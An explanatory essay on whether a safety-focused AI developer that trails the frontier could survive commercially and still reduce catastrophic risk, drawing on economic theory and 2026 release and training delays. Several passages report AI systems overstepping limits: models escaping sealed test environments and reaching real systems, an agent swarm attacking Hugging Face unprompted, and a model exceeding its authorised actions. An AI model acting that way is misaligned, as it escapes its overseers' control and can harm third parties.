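# Careful AI developers that survive commercially but no longer set the frontier

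## How a careful AI developer could survive and stop leading

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In 2026 the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. All of them spend money and time on keeping their systems from doing harm, though not in equal amounts. A company that spends much more than its rivals may finish its models later. It could still make a good profit from customers who want a reliable supplier more than they want the most capable model. Its survival might not make the world safer, though, because its rivals would be building the most powerful systems in the meantime.

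A *careful developer* is an AI company that gives up substantial money or time for safety measures that its rivals skip. The term describes conduct, so anyone who applies it to a firm, including the firm itself, has to argue for it. No company holds the label without dispute. Anthropic claims it most openly, but the blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls its standard "woefully inadequate" and its willingness to make such sacrifices uneven. A critic at Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company can check its delays.

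### Frontier models and their price

A model, the core of an AI system, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The think tank Third Way describes frontier models as the most advanced ever created, able to reason through complex problems, write software and power agents (programs that use digital tools on their own). The *frontier* is the most capable set of models in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. In an October 2026 post quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably lost a good part of a lead of several months by doing so. If he is right, most people could not buy the world's best model during those months.

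Lawmakers need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable", because they want to attach duties to it. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists three American states and the European Union as having statutes on frontier models. California's law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power and take in more than $500 million a year, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* weighs other options, including defining these models by what they can do or where their developers deploy them. A computing-power threshold stays fixed until lawmakers amend the statute, while the best models keep improving. A company can therefore legally count as a frontier developer even if it is a *trailing developer*, one whose best model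 is clearly behind the frontier by a lag that can be stated in months. To *set the frontier* is to decide what the most capable models are, when they appear and with what safeguards.

Training accounts for most of the expense. In pre-training, the longest stage, many specialised chips run together while a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until it predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards success. In the prospectus for its November 2026 initial public offering, Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026).

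"Many millions" gives little idea of the total cost, because every finished model depends on a great deal of research and many trial runs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, according to the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Other developers may divide their spending differently. Developers also have to order capacity long before they need it. Anthropic's commitments for computing infrastructure exceed $600 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Agreements of this kind can oblige a company to pay even for chips it doesn't use, which makes waiting expensive.

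### What safety costs consist of

*Safety cost* is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up for safety. Researchers often call it the alignment tax, where alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend.

Testing is the most familiar expense. Before a release, a developer's staff and outside evaluators try to make the model do dangerous things, such as planning an attack or breaking into a computer. Besides paying the testers, somebody must build a sealed environment and keep it sealed. In 2026 an error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner left one of these environments connected to the internet, and four Anthropic models got into real computer systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company then suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement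 learning.

A developer may finish a model and then hold it back. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. A milder option is to give the model to selected partners first, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have done, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Either way, the developer has already paid for the training and earns little or nothing from the model until its full release.

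Delaying training works differently, because the developer postpones the expense along with the product. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). After OpenAI paused some training that August, Helen Toner, a former member of its board, argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed number of weeks, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On her view, a developer can't know in advance how much a delay will cost, since that depends on how long the safety work takes.

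Safety and security work also requires people and chips. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Later that year it began moving more than 100 other employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These employees would otherwise have been improving products and training new models. Anthropic runs all its chips as one shared pool, and customers already want more computing power than the pool can supply, as Tom's Hardware notes. While a chip is running a safety experiment, it can't train the next model or earn revenue.

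Performance is harder to quantify. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses will also block some questions from honest virologists, who may then switch to another developer.

Only some of this spending makes a developer careful or puts it behind its rivals. Anthropic's delays were partly meant to prevent theft of its model weights, which any company would want to do for commercial reasons. The spending puts a developer behind only to the extent that it exceeds what its rivals spend.

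### What counts as a catastrophe

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm as severe as mass death or people permanently losing control over AI systems. Lawmakers often use a lower threshold. Maldonado gives mass casualties or billion-dollar damage as examples of the harm they mean.

Developers and their critics mostly worry about two ways such harm could happen. Somebody might use a model to make a biological weapon or to attack the computers a country depends on. Or a system might pursue aims its developers never gave it, and they might fail to stop it. Anthropic raised both possibilities with investors in its prospectus, which mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that could resist shutdown, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

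An incident in July 2026 fell far short of the definition, but it shows why some people in the industry worry. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, without being asked to. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that within six to twelve months, a swarm with greater abilities and the same disregard for instructions could be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The damage in this one executive's forecast would far exceed the lawmakers' billion-dollar mark, but would not by itself amount to mass death or a permanent loss of control. Amodei's larger fear was that the damage would keep growing as the systems improved.

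In both routes, the danger depends on what a model can do, and new abilities appear first at the frontier.

### Marram, a year behind

Marram is a hypothetical company, with numbers made up to keep the arithmetic easy. It starts level with its rivals, who finish a new model every six months and put it on sale at once. Unlike them, Marram spends six weeks securing its computers before each training run, gives outside testers four weeks with each finished model, and then supplies only a few trusted partners for two weeks. These steps add about three months, so each model takes Marram nine months. Like its rivals, it begins work on the next model only when the last one is on sale.

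| New model | Rivals release it in month | Marram releases its equal in month | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Second | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Third | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| Fourth | 24 | 36 | 12 |

None of Marram's delays lasted longer than six weeks, but they kept recurring, so after four models it is a year behind. If it had paused once for three months and then matched its rivals' speed, it would have stayed three months behind. To keep the lag at a year, it would have to match their speed from now on.

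Real lags would not grow so evenly. Marram could shorten its delays by testing a model during training, or by copying methods that its rivals publish. But developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, so a weaker model would slow Marram's engineers down. How much a year's lag matters also depends on how close the leaders are to one another. ABC News cites Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Marram would have left the leading group and would be about level with the Chinese developers, or behind them.

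Marram's customers are hospitals and banks. A hospital uses its model to draft discharge letters and sort billing codes, and a bank uses it to summarise complaints and check loan files. Last year's best model can do this work. The hospital's managers care more about where patient records go, whether the model will behave next month as it does today, and what they can show an inspector if something goes wrong. Marram's long, expensive testing made it late, but also produced documents that address these concerns and help it sell its model. Customers like these, with special needs that the market leaders serve poorly, make up a *niche*.

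Marram's revenue pays for its staff and the chips that run its model, and the company spends what is left on training new models much smaller than the leaders'. It stays solvent and independent for years, which is all that *commercial survival* means, whatever its market share. Anthropic's accounts give some reason to think this could work financially. In the first half of 2026 the company kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Research and training were the main source of its operating loss, and a company willing to trail the frontier could cut that spending. But Anthropic earns those margins with models at or near the frontier, and a company whose models were a year behind would probably have to charge less.

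The doubtful step is whether buyers would stay loyal. Anthropic hopes that customers, recruits and the public will reward safe practices until rivals copy them, which it calls the race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works with recruits, who tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. He claims only that there is "sometimes" a similar effect with customers, and his company gains if people believe it. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*, but that count doesn't show whether they are paying for safety.

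Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects the slowdown with a period when the company's models had lost ground to rivals' in practical use, but also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Buyers may have noticed the difference in quality, though revenue still grew quickly. This evidence is not specific to hospitals or banks. The example assumes they would stay with a supplier a year behind, and a leader could prove this wrong by hiring a compliance department and offering the same documents with a better model.

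### The question

If Marram is profitable and independent after ten years, and its hospitals are happy, would its existence change the chance of a catastrophe from systems that other companies build?

Answering this requires comparing two worlds that start with the same rivals and technology, one in which Marram thrives and one in which nobody ever founds it. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe caused by other developers' systems in the world with Marram, and *q* the chance in the world without it. The value of Marram's survival in reducing this risk is *q* − *p*, which is positive if Marram lowers the risk, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it raises the risk. Marram's *influence* is the difference its existence makes to how people build and use the most capable systems. Without any influence, *p* and *q* are equal.

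Anthropic's founders set themselves a similar comparison. According to Amodei, they hoped the world would face less danger from AI, including other companies' models, with Anthropic in it than without it. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, but less powerfully. For a company a year behind, the comparison depends on how much weaker the effect is. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach could not fully remove.

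An economist could settle whether a careful firm can stay in business from Marram's accounts, its prices and its customers' habits, but none of those would show what its rivals were training. The benefit to Marram's own customers doesn't settle anything about catastrophe either. A hospital with a well-tested model may send out fewer wrong discharge letters than one with a careless supplier, which would be better for patients, but that alone would not change the gap between *q* and *p*. Some people in the industry reject the idea of a comfortable place behind the leaders. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, which Futurism quotes, argues that if a responsible developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

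## Survival and influence as two separate things in economics

Commercial survival and influence often go together, since a firm that closes loses its chance to set an example or lobby a government. But a firm can have either one without the other.

| | Rivals build differently because of the firm | Rivals build much as they would have anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm survives | Volvo in the decades after 1959, when it introduced a seat belt that other carmakers adopted | A brewpub that sells its own beer in one town |
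| The firm does not survive | Netscape, whose security protocol outlived it | Quibi, a video service for phones that opened and closed in 2020 |

Netscape made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s. In 1995 it released the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol that encrypts what a browser and a website send each other, so that a shopper can send a card number without a stranger reading it. Microsoft then gave its own browser away with Windows, and Netscape lost most of its users. AOL, an internet provider, completed its purchase of Netscape in March 1999. Two months earlier, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, had issued a revision of SSL renamed Transport Layer Security (TLS). AOL stopped supporting the Netscape browser in 2008. Browsers still use later versions of TLS for every address that begins with "https".

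This is a weak precedent for a trailing developer because Netscape led its market when it released SSL, and any rival browser that wanted to reach the same secure websites had to use the same protocol. Netscape's influence lasted after it lost its lead, but it had gained that influence by leading. Netscape also does not deserve credit for all encryption on the web, since other companies were working on the problem and Microsoft had a competing protocol in 1995. Its influence is only the difference between TLS and whatever the web would have used instead.

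### Competition and avoidable costs

Economists have an old argument for why a firm like Marram should not last. If it pays for things its rivals do without, they can undercut it until it closes.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave the argument its evolutionary form. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road. An observer might call them wise, although they were lucky. In Alchian's account, firms that make a profit likewise survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Milton Friedman argued similarly in 1953 that a business that happens to behave as a profit-maximiser gains the resources to expand, while one that doesn't tends to lose resources and can keep going only with money from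 outside.

Alchian's test is less severe than the slogan about avoidable costs. A firm needs some profit, not the largest possible profit, and has to do well only against its actual competitors. Suppose serving a hospital for a month costs a rival $90 and costs Marram $100 because of its testing. If hospitals see no difference between the two, the rival can charge $95, and Marram loses $5 on every customer it keeps at that price. If hospitals will pay Marram $110 because it can show them its test records, it makes $10 per customer, twice the rival's $5. A safety cost therefore drives a firm out of business only when too few customers will pay for it.

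Selection may also be slow, because only a few companies build frontier models. The economist Sidney Winter objected to Alchian that weak competition puts only weak pressure on firms. Friedman's exception for outside money matters a great deal here, because careful and reckless developers alike can survive while losing money if investors are willing to cover the losses. Anthropic made a large net loss in the first half of 2026 and then turned to the stock market for more money.

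A careful developer's long survival also would not prove that its caution had helped. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who saw only those pairs might think they were skilled, though they had lasted by chance.

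None of this reasoning covers influence. Marram makes the same $10 from a hospital whatever its rivals are training. Alchian also described a process that comes closer, in which firms that don't know what works imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Imitation could spread a careful firm's habits, but only if its rivals regard it as a success and credit its caution for that success. A frontier developer looking for something to copy would probably look first at whichever firm was earning the most.

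### Traders who lose their money and still move prices

Friedman extended the argument to financial markets. He held that traders with mistaken beliefs would keep losing money, would not survive, and therefore could not affect prices in the long run. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) rejects that last inference, using a mathematical model to show that a trader can have a large effect on prices even when his wealth has become negligible.

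The paper's 2004 draft begins with an example economy that will produce some amount *D* between 0 and 1, with probability density 2*D*, so higher amounts are more likely. People can buy a share, which pays *D*, a bond, which always pays 1, or claims that pay only if *D* takes a particular value. Everyone has logarithmic utility, so an extra unit is worth 1/*C* to a person consuming *C*, and people who consume less value it more. All prices are measured in bonds, and the share sells for 1/2.

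Now a newcomer arrives with very little money and an obsession with disaster. He picks a small number δ and buys claims that pay him a fraction 1 − δ of everything the economy produces if output falls below δ, and a small fixed amount otherwise. The share then loses about half its price.

1. If output falls below δ, everybody else has to live on the fraction δ that the newcomer has left them.
2. They would be desperate for an extra unit in that situation, so they sell him these claims only at a very high price, roughly 1/(2δ) times what it would otherwise have been.
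3. Disaster is very unlikely, with a probability of δ², but its claims are now so expensive that together they are worth about as much as the claims on all other outcomes.
4. The bond pays out in full in a disaster and the share pays almost nothing. The bond therefore becomes much more valuable compared with the share, whose price in bonds drops to about 1/4.

When δ is 0.01, Kogan and colleagues' formulas give a share price of about 0.248, and the newcomer owns roughly 3% of all wealth. When δ is 0.001, he owns about 0.3%, and the share price is still only 0.249. The effect on the price can persist even as his wealth approaches zero.

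The rest of the paper follows two traders over a long period, one who knows the true odds and one who is persistently wrong about them. In one calculation, the mistaken trader is a pessimist who starts with half of all wealth. Halfway through, the disaster hasn't come and he is down to 1%. He now has little effect on most prices, but he is still betting on extremely bad outcomes and still strongly affects the price of those bets. He does this without heavy borrowing, by holding too few shares for a long time. The reverse can also happen. In the abstract of a 2003 version, Kogan and colleagues mention related work in which irrational traders survive and may have no effect on prices.

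These results come from a model and have limits. A pessimist's influence lasts for a long stretch of the model's time but eventually disappears. In a later paper with a more general model, Kogan and colleagues concluded that Friedman's view is correct for some economies, such as those whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. They did establish that nobody can infer a trader's influence from his survival, or his lack of influence from his ruin.

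### How far this applies to AI developers

The comparison is a reason not to judge a developer's influence by its market share alone. A developer with 1% of the revenue could, in principle, have a large influence if it acted where small changes have large effects. The trader has power in rare, extreme situations, and a trailing developer might too. After a serious accident, for example, lawmakers might ask whether any company had stayed in business with stricter testing, and a small developer could show that it was possible.

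But the trader has an advantage that no AI developer has. Everybody in his market buys and sells at the same prices, so his bets affect even people who have never heard of him and would disagree with him if they had. No shared price connects Marram's testing to another company's training run, so a rival can ignore Marram without harming itself.

The nearest thing to a shared price is the cost of scarce inputs that all developers need, such as chips or experienced researchers. If Marram hired a few of the best people in the field, its rivals would have to pay more for the rest. This would probably slow the leaders very little, because a company that had given up the frontier would be buying much less than they were. Another difference is that the trader affects prices by betting on the outcomes in which resources are scarcest, whereas a trailing developer has left the frontier, where the danger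 is.

The trader's influence isn't good, either, because he pushes prices away from what a well-informed market would set. A developer could likewise change how others build in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, perhaps by publishing a training method that a careless rival then uses. In that case *p* would be larger than *q*, and Marram's influence would have been harmful.

### Why specialists prosper beside giants

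In some industries, small, expensive firms have grown more numerous as the industry consolidated, though Friedman and Alchian would lead one to expect them to vanish. The sociologist Glenn Carroll, drawing on the history of American newspapers, explained this in 1985 with a theory he called resource partitioning, in which the resources are mainly customers.

Most customers want something close to the average, so large general firms compete for the centre of the market, where size lowers costs and the bigger firms drive out the smaller. Some of the losing firms' customers wanted something a little further from the average. According to George (2002), in an article for Stanford's business school, the survivors may find it too costly to serve these customers, which leaves room for small specialists.

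Suppose customers' tastes run along a line from 0 to 100, and three general firms serve the stretches from 20 to 60, 30 to 70 and 40 to 80. Together they cover 20 to 80, which leaves the outer 40 points to specialists. If the middle firm drives out the other two and still serves only 30 to 70, the room for specialists grows to 60 points. It is then easier to start a small firm, even though the market has gone from three large firms to one. Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan state in *Organizational processes of resource partitioning* that dominance by large firms improves specialists' chances only in certain circumstances.

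Beer is the best-known case. The United States had 43 brewing firms in 1983, when management scholars treated the industry as a standard example of how size shuts out newcomers. By mid-2000 it had more than 1,400 breweries, George reports, and almost all of the new ones were small producers that cared about craftsmanship and taste. The earlier figure counts firms and the later one breweries, so the two aren't directly comparable. Yet over the same decades, mass producers increasingly dominated the market.

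Carroll and Anand Swaminathan studied this in a 2000 paper, using records of when breweries of each type opened and closed. AcaWiki's *Why the microbrewery movement* lists their hypotheses. One was that more specialists open and fewer close as the market becomes more concentrated. Another was that a firm competing on size is more likely to fail the further it is below its largest competitors. Carroll and Swaminathan reported strong support for the theory. Together, the two hypotheses suggest that mid-sized firms struggle because they are too large to live on a few devoted customers and too small to match the largest firms' costs. Swaminathan advised owners of successful microbreweries to be careful about expanding, according to UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*. A careful AI developer with a profitable niche might also be tempted to grow back towards the centre of the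 market.

The beer study is also relevant to the worry that a leader could offer Marram's hospitals the same documents with a better model. The big brewers tried something similar with specialty beers. George writes that some of these were as good as the small brewers' beers and more consistent, but they failed to stop the small firms because drinkers cared who had made the beer. Some of the big brewers even hid their connection with their own specialty labels.

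Hospitals may be less loyal, since they buy software to do a job. Carroll and Swaminathan found that being small doesn't appeal to customers in every market. Small airlines advertise their ties to large ones, and people in Hong Kong remembered home brewing for its uneven quality and poor hygiene. The gaps at the edges of the market could also close in AI. A brewer needs a different recipe for each taste, but one general model can draft discharge letters, write software and check loan files, so a leader may be able to serve customers far from its main market cheaply.

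If the niche holds, its prosperity is easy to misread. If four frontier developers became two, and the survivors concentrated on their biggest markets and neglected small hospitals, Marram's sales would rise sharply. Its managers might tell investors that the world had begun to reward caution, when sales had risen because the leaders had become more dominant. The same growth could come from a change in what customers demand of every supplier, and Marram's revenue alone would not show which had happened.

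Better evidence of influence would come from changes to the leaders' main products. The large brewers responded to the craft movement by adding specialty labels alongside their existing brands. A leading AI developer could respond to Marram the same way, by selling hospitals a specially tested edition of its model while training the next one as planned.

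## What it means to set the frontier, and what delay costs

A leading developer could sell hospitals a specially tested edition of its model and still decide alone what to train next, when to release it and with which safeguards. The frontier depends on such decisions, and one company's control over the frontier depends on the size of its lead and on what it has built but not yet sold.

### Four positions

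A company leads when it has the most capable model on the market. A company a few months behind sells a slightly weaker model, and its next release may put it in the lead. A developer a year behind, such as Marram, would have to improve faster than the leaders for a long time to catch up.

The remaining position is hard to see from outside, because a company can have a stronger model than any on sale and keep it unreleased. Anthropic did this with Mythos in the first half of 2026 and was doing so again by the autumn. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks working inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October and had released none of them when METR published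 on 5 November. Some may have reached customers under other names since then. Ranking companies by what they sell could give the wrong order at such times.

A company is at the frontier if it has one of the most capable current models, so several companies can be there at once. To set the frontier, a company must also make choices that its rivals can't quickly cancel out.

Suppose the leader withholds its new model for 16 weeks, and its closest rival is 7 weeks behind and doesn't wait. The public gets an equally capable model after 7 weeks, from the rival and with the rival's safeguards. The leader has delayed the frontier by 7 weeks. For the other 9 weeks, it loses sales without delaying the frontier any further. A company that withholds a model for *h* weeks, with its nearest rival *g* weeks behind, therefore delays the public frontier by the smaller of *h* and *g*.

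A company that hurries faces no similar limit. It can advance the frontier alone by releasing something better than anyone else has. Amodei says the race to the top works best for a company in the lead but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### How often the lead changes

Estimating *g* requires comparing models, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It counted 17 changes of lead on the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. This fits Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, a gap small enough that one new release can change the ranking.

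ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, towards the lower end of Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months. It estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. ChinaTalk likens them to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. They train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and adopt efficient techniques that American companies have already proved.

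Any lag in months also depends on the starting date. In October 2026, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic had had Mythos for about eight months by then, but the public had been able to use it for only about four. GLM-5.3's lag at this one skill was therefore about eight months counting from when Anthropic had Mythos, or about four counting from its public release.

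Users also disagree on who leads. In a round-up from late November 2026, Mowshowitz quoted a user who said that Google's new Gemini Neon had solved problems no other model could, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The journalist Kelsey Piper called Google's models "unbeatable" at running an experiment and analysing the results. The same round-up put OpenAI's Astra well ahead for writing prose.

With this much turnover, a handful of companies set the frontier between them, and none could set it alone for more than a few weeks unless its lead was unusually large. Each chose the safeguards for its own models and could delay the frontier for about as long as the next company needed to catch up. The index may overstate the turnover, though, because Epoch can only rank models with published results. One company could have had the best model for many months without releasing it while the public ranking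 kept changing.

### Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic had Mythos-class models by February 2026. In April it announced that it would not offer Mythos to the general public until it had better safeguards. B1 TV's *Anthropic se laudă cu noul Mithos IA* reports why. Although Anthropic had not trained Mythos to look for security flaws, it found flaws, some of them 20 years old, in some of the world's most secure operating systems. In a test, it also got out of its sealed environment, as an engineer had suggested, and emailed the engineer to say so.

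Anthropic gave the model to organisations such as Amazon, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so they could search for flaws in their own and other widely used software. By May a few dozen organisations were testing it, according to Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*. Anthropic made the model generally available in June, once the company had stronger protection against cyberattacks.

On 21 October, Amodei replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). One was to limit biological questions strictly, which he said rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic. Another was the Mythos hold, which by his account probably used up much of the company's lead. If some of that lead remained in June, no rival had yet matched Mythos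 in public, and the hold delayed the public frontier by the full four months. The hold would then be the clearest case that year of one company setting the frontier, though the estimate of the lead is Amodei's own.

Anthropic's sales grew quickly during the hold. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in May 2026 that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's customers were using its weaker models. Nobody knows how much more the company would have earned by selling Mythos from February, and publicity about a model too dangerous to release may have helped it sell its other models.

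Sales after June are no easier to interpret. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic that month to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Weak summer sales would not show what the hold had cost, because the order could have caused them.

Anthropic's staff, however, already had access to Mythos while outsiders waited. The company lost sales and some of its market lead by holding the model back, but its researchers could keep using their best model to build the next one. The delay may even have protected its lead over Chinese developers, who can't learn from a model they can't use. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical case in which Chinese companies gain six months of progress by following American work. If American companies then hold their models back for an extra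 six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. A rival that doesn't depend on copying loses much less and can use the time to catch up.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model because it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in the company's own tests. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got round security measures and reached the internet.

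OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol 6.2 in November, so its customers may have waited only a month or so longer than planned for a new flagship. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but thought it less useful than before in many ways, and he kept working mostly with Opus 5.5.

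It is unclear how much the decision cost OpenAI, which already had an earlier Astra model to sell. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company unconcerned about catastrophe might have withheld it too. Part of the delay was therefore ordinary quality control, and only the rest counts as a cost of safety.

### Six weeks in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November covered several measures, which some headlines merged into one. Anthropic had postponed pre-training from November to January, and would extend the delay if its work on security and alignment was not good enough by then. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic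 had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic was also starting an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt.

Unlike a hold on release, a delay in pre-training does not reduce sales until the new model would have been ready. From then on, everything built on that model is late unless the company makes up the time. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic's existing models stayed available. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The training delay would probably not reduce sales before 2027.

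Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is slightly shorter than the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, so a delay that long could be enough to lose a typical lead.

On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Google's claim that Neon ranked first on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On the day Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

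Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, opened roughly 7% higher on the morning of the essay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Several things besides approval of the company's caution could explain the rise.

- MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking those indexes had to buy the shares. Traders who expected this could have bought in the morning to sell to the funds later.
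- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that some experts doubted them, but some investors may have taken them as a sign of technical strength.
- The training delay was old news. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it had put off pre-training by more than a month, so investors who had read it already knew.

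A fair test would also subtract the morning's movement in similar companies' shares. The rise gives no reason to think investors saw the delay as a serious loss, but it is only weak evidence that they wanted a delay.

### Checking a delay from outside

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the delay because they can't verify its dates. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough, and it has published no standard that others could use to judge whether it resumed too early.

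One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the pause might be less than it seems, because Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one group of models and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would in a normal cycle. Anthropic's three training runs that ended between July and October are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with Anthropic having been able to start the next run at once and choosing to wait.

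Some evidence suggests that Anthropic really moved the date. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another of StanislavKrym's readers thought someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice whatever the true dates were.

Outsiders can check a hold on release more easily than a delay in training. Organisations outside Anthropic were using Mythos from April, so they know it existed well before June, but a training run that hasn't started leaves nothing to inspect. Anthropic could fix part of the problem by giving its planned dates in advance to the independent evaluators who now work inside the company.

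### How a lag grows when models help to build models

The delays in 2026 lasted weeks or months. Whether they have lasting effects depends on how much the best models speed up building the next ones.

METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on this. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

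The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure faster growth in computing power had not caused this. METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than replacing them.

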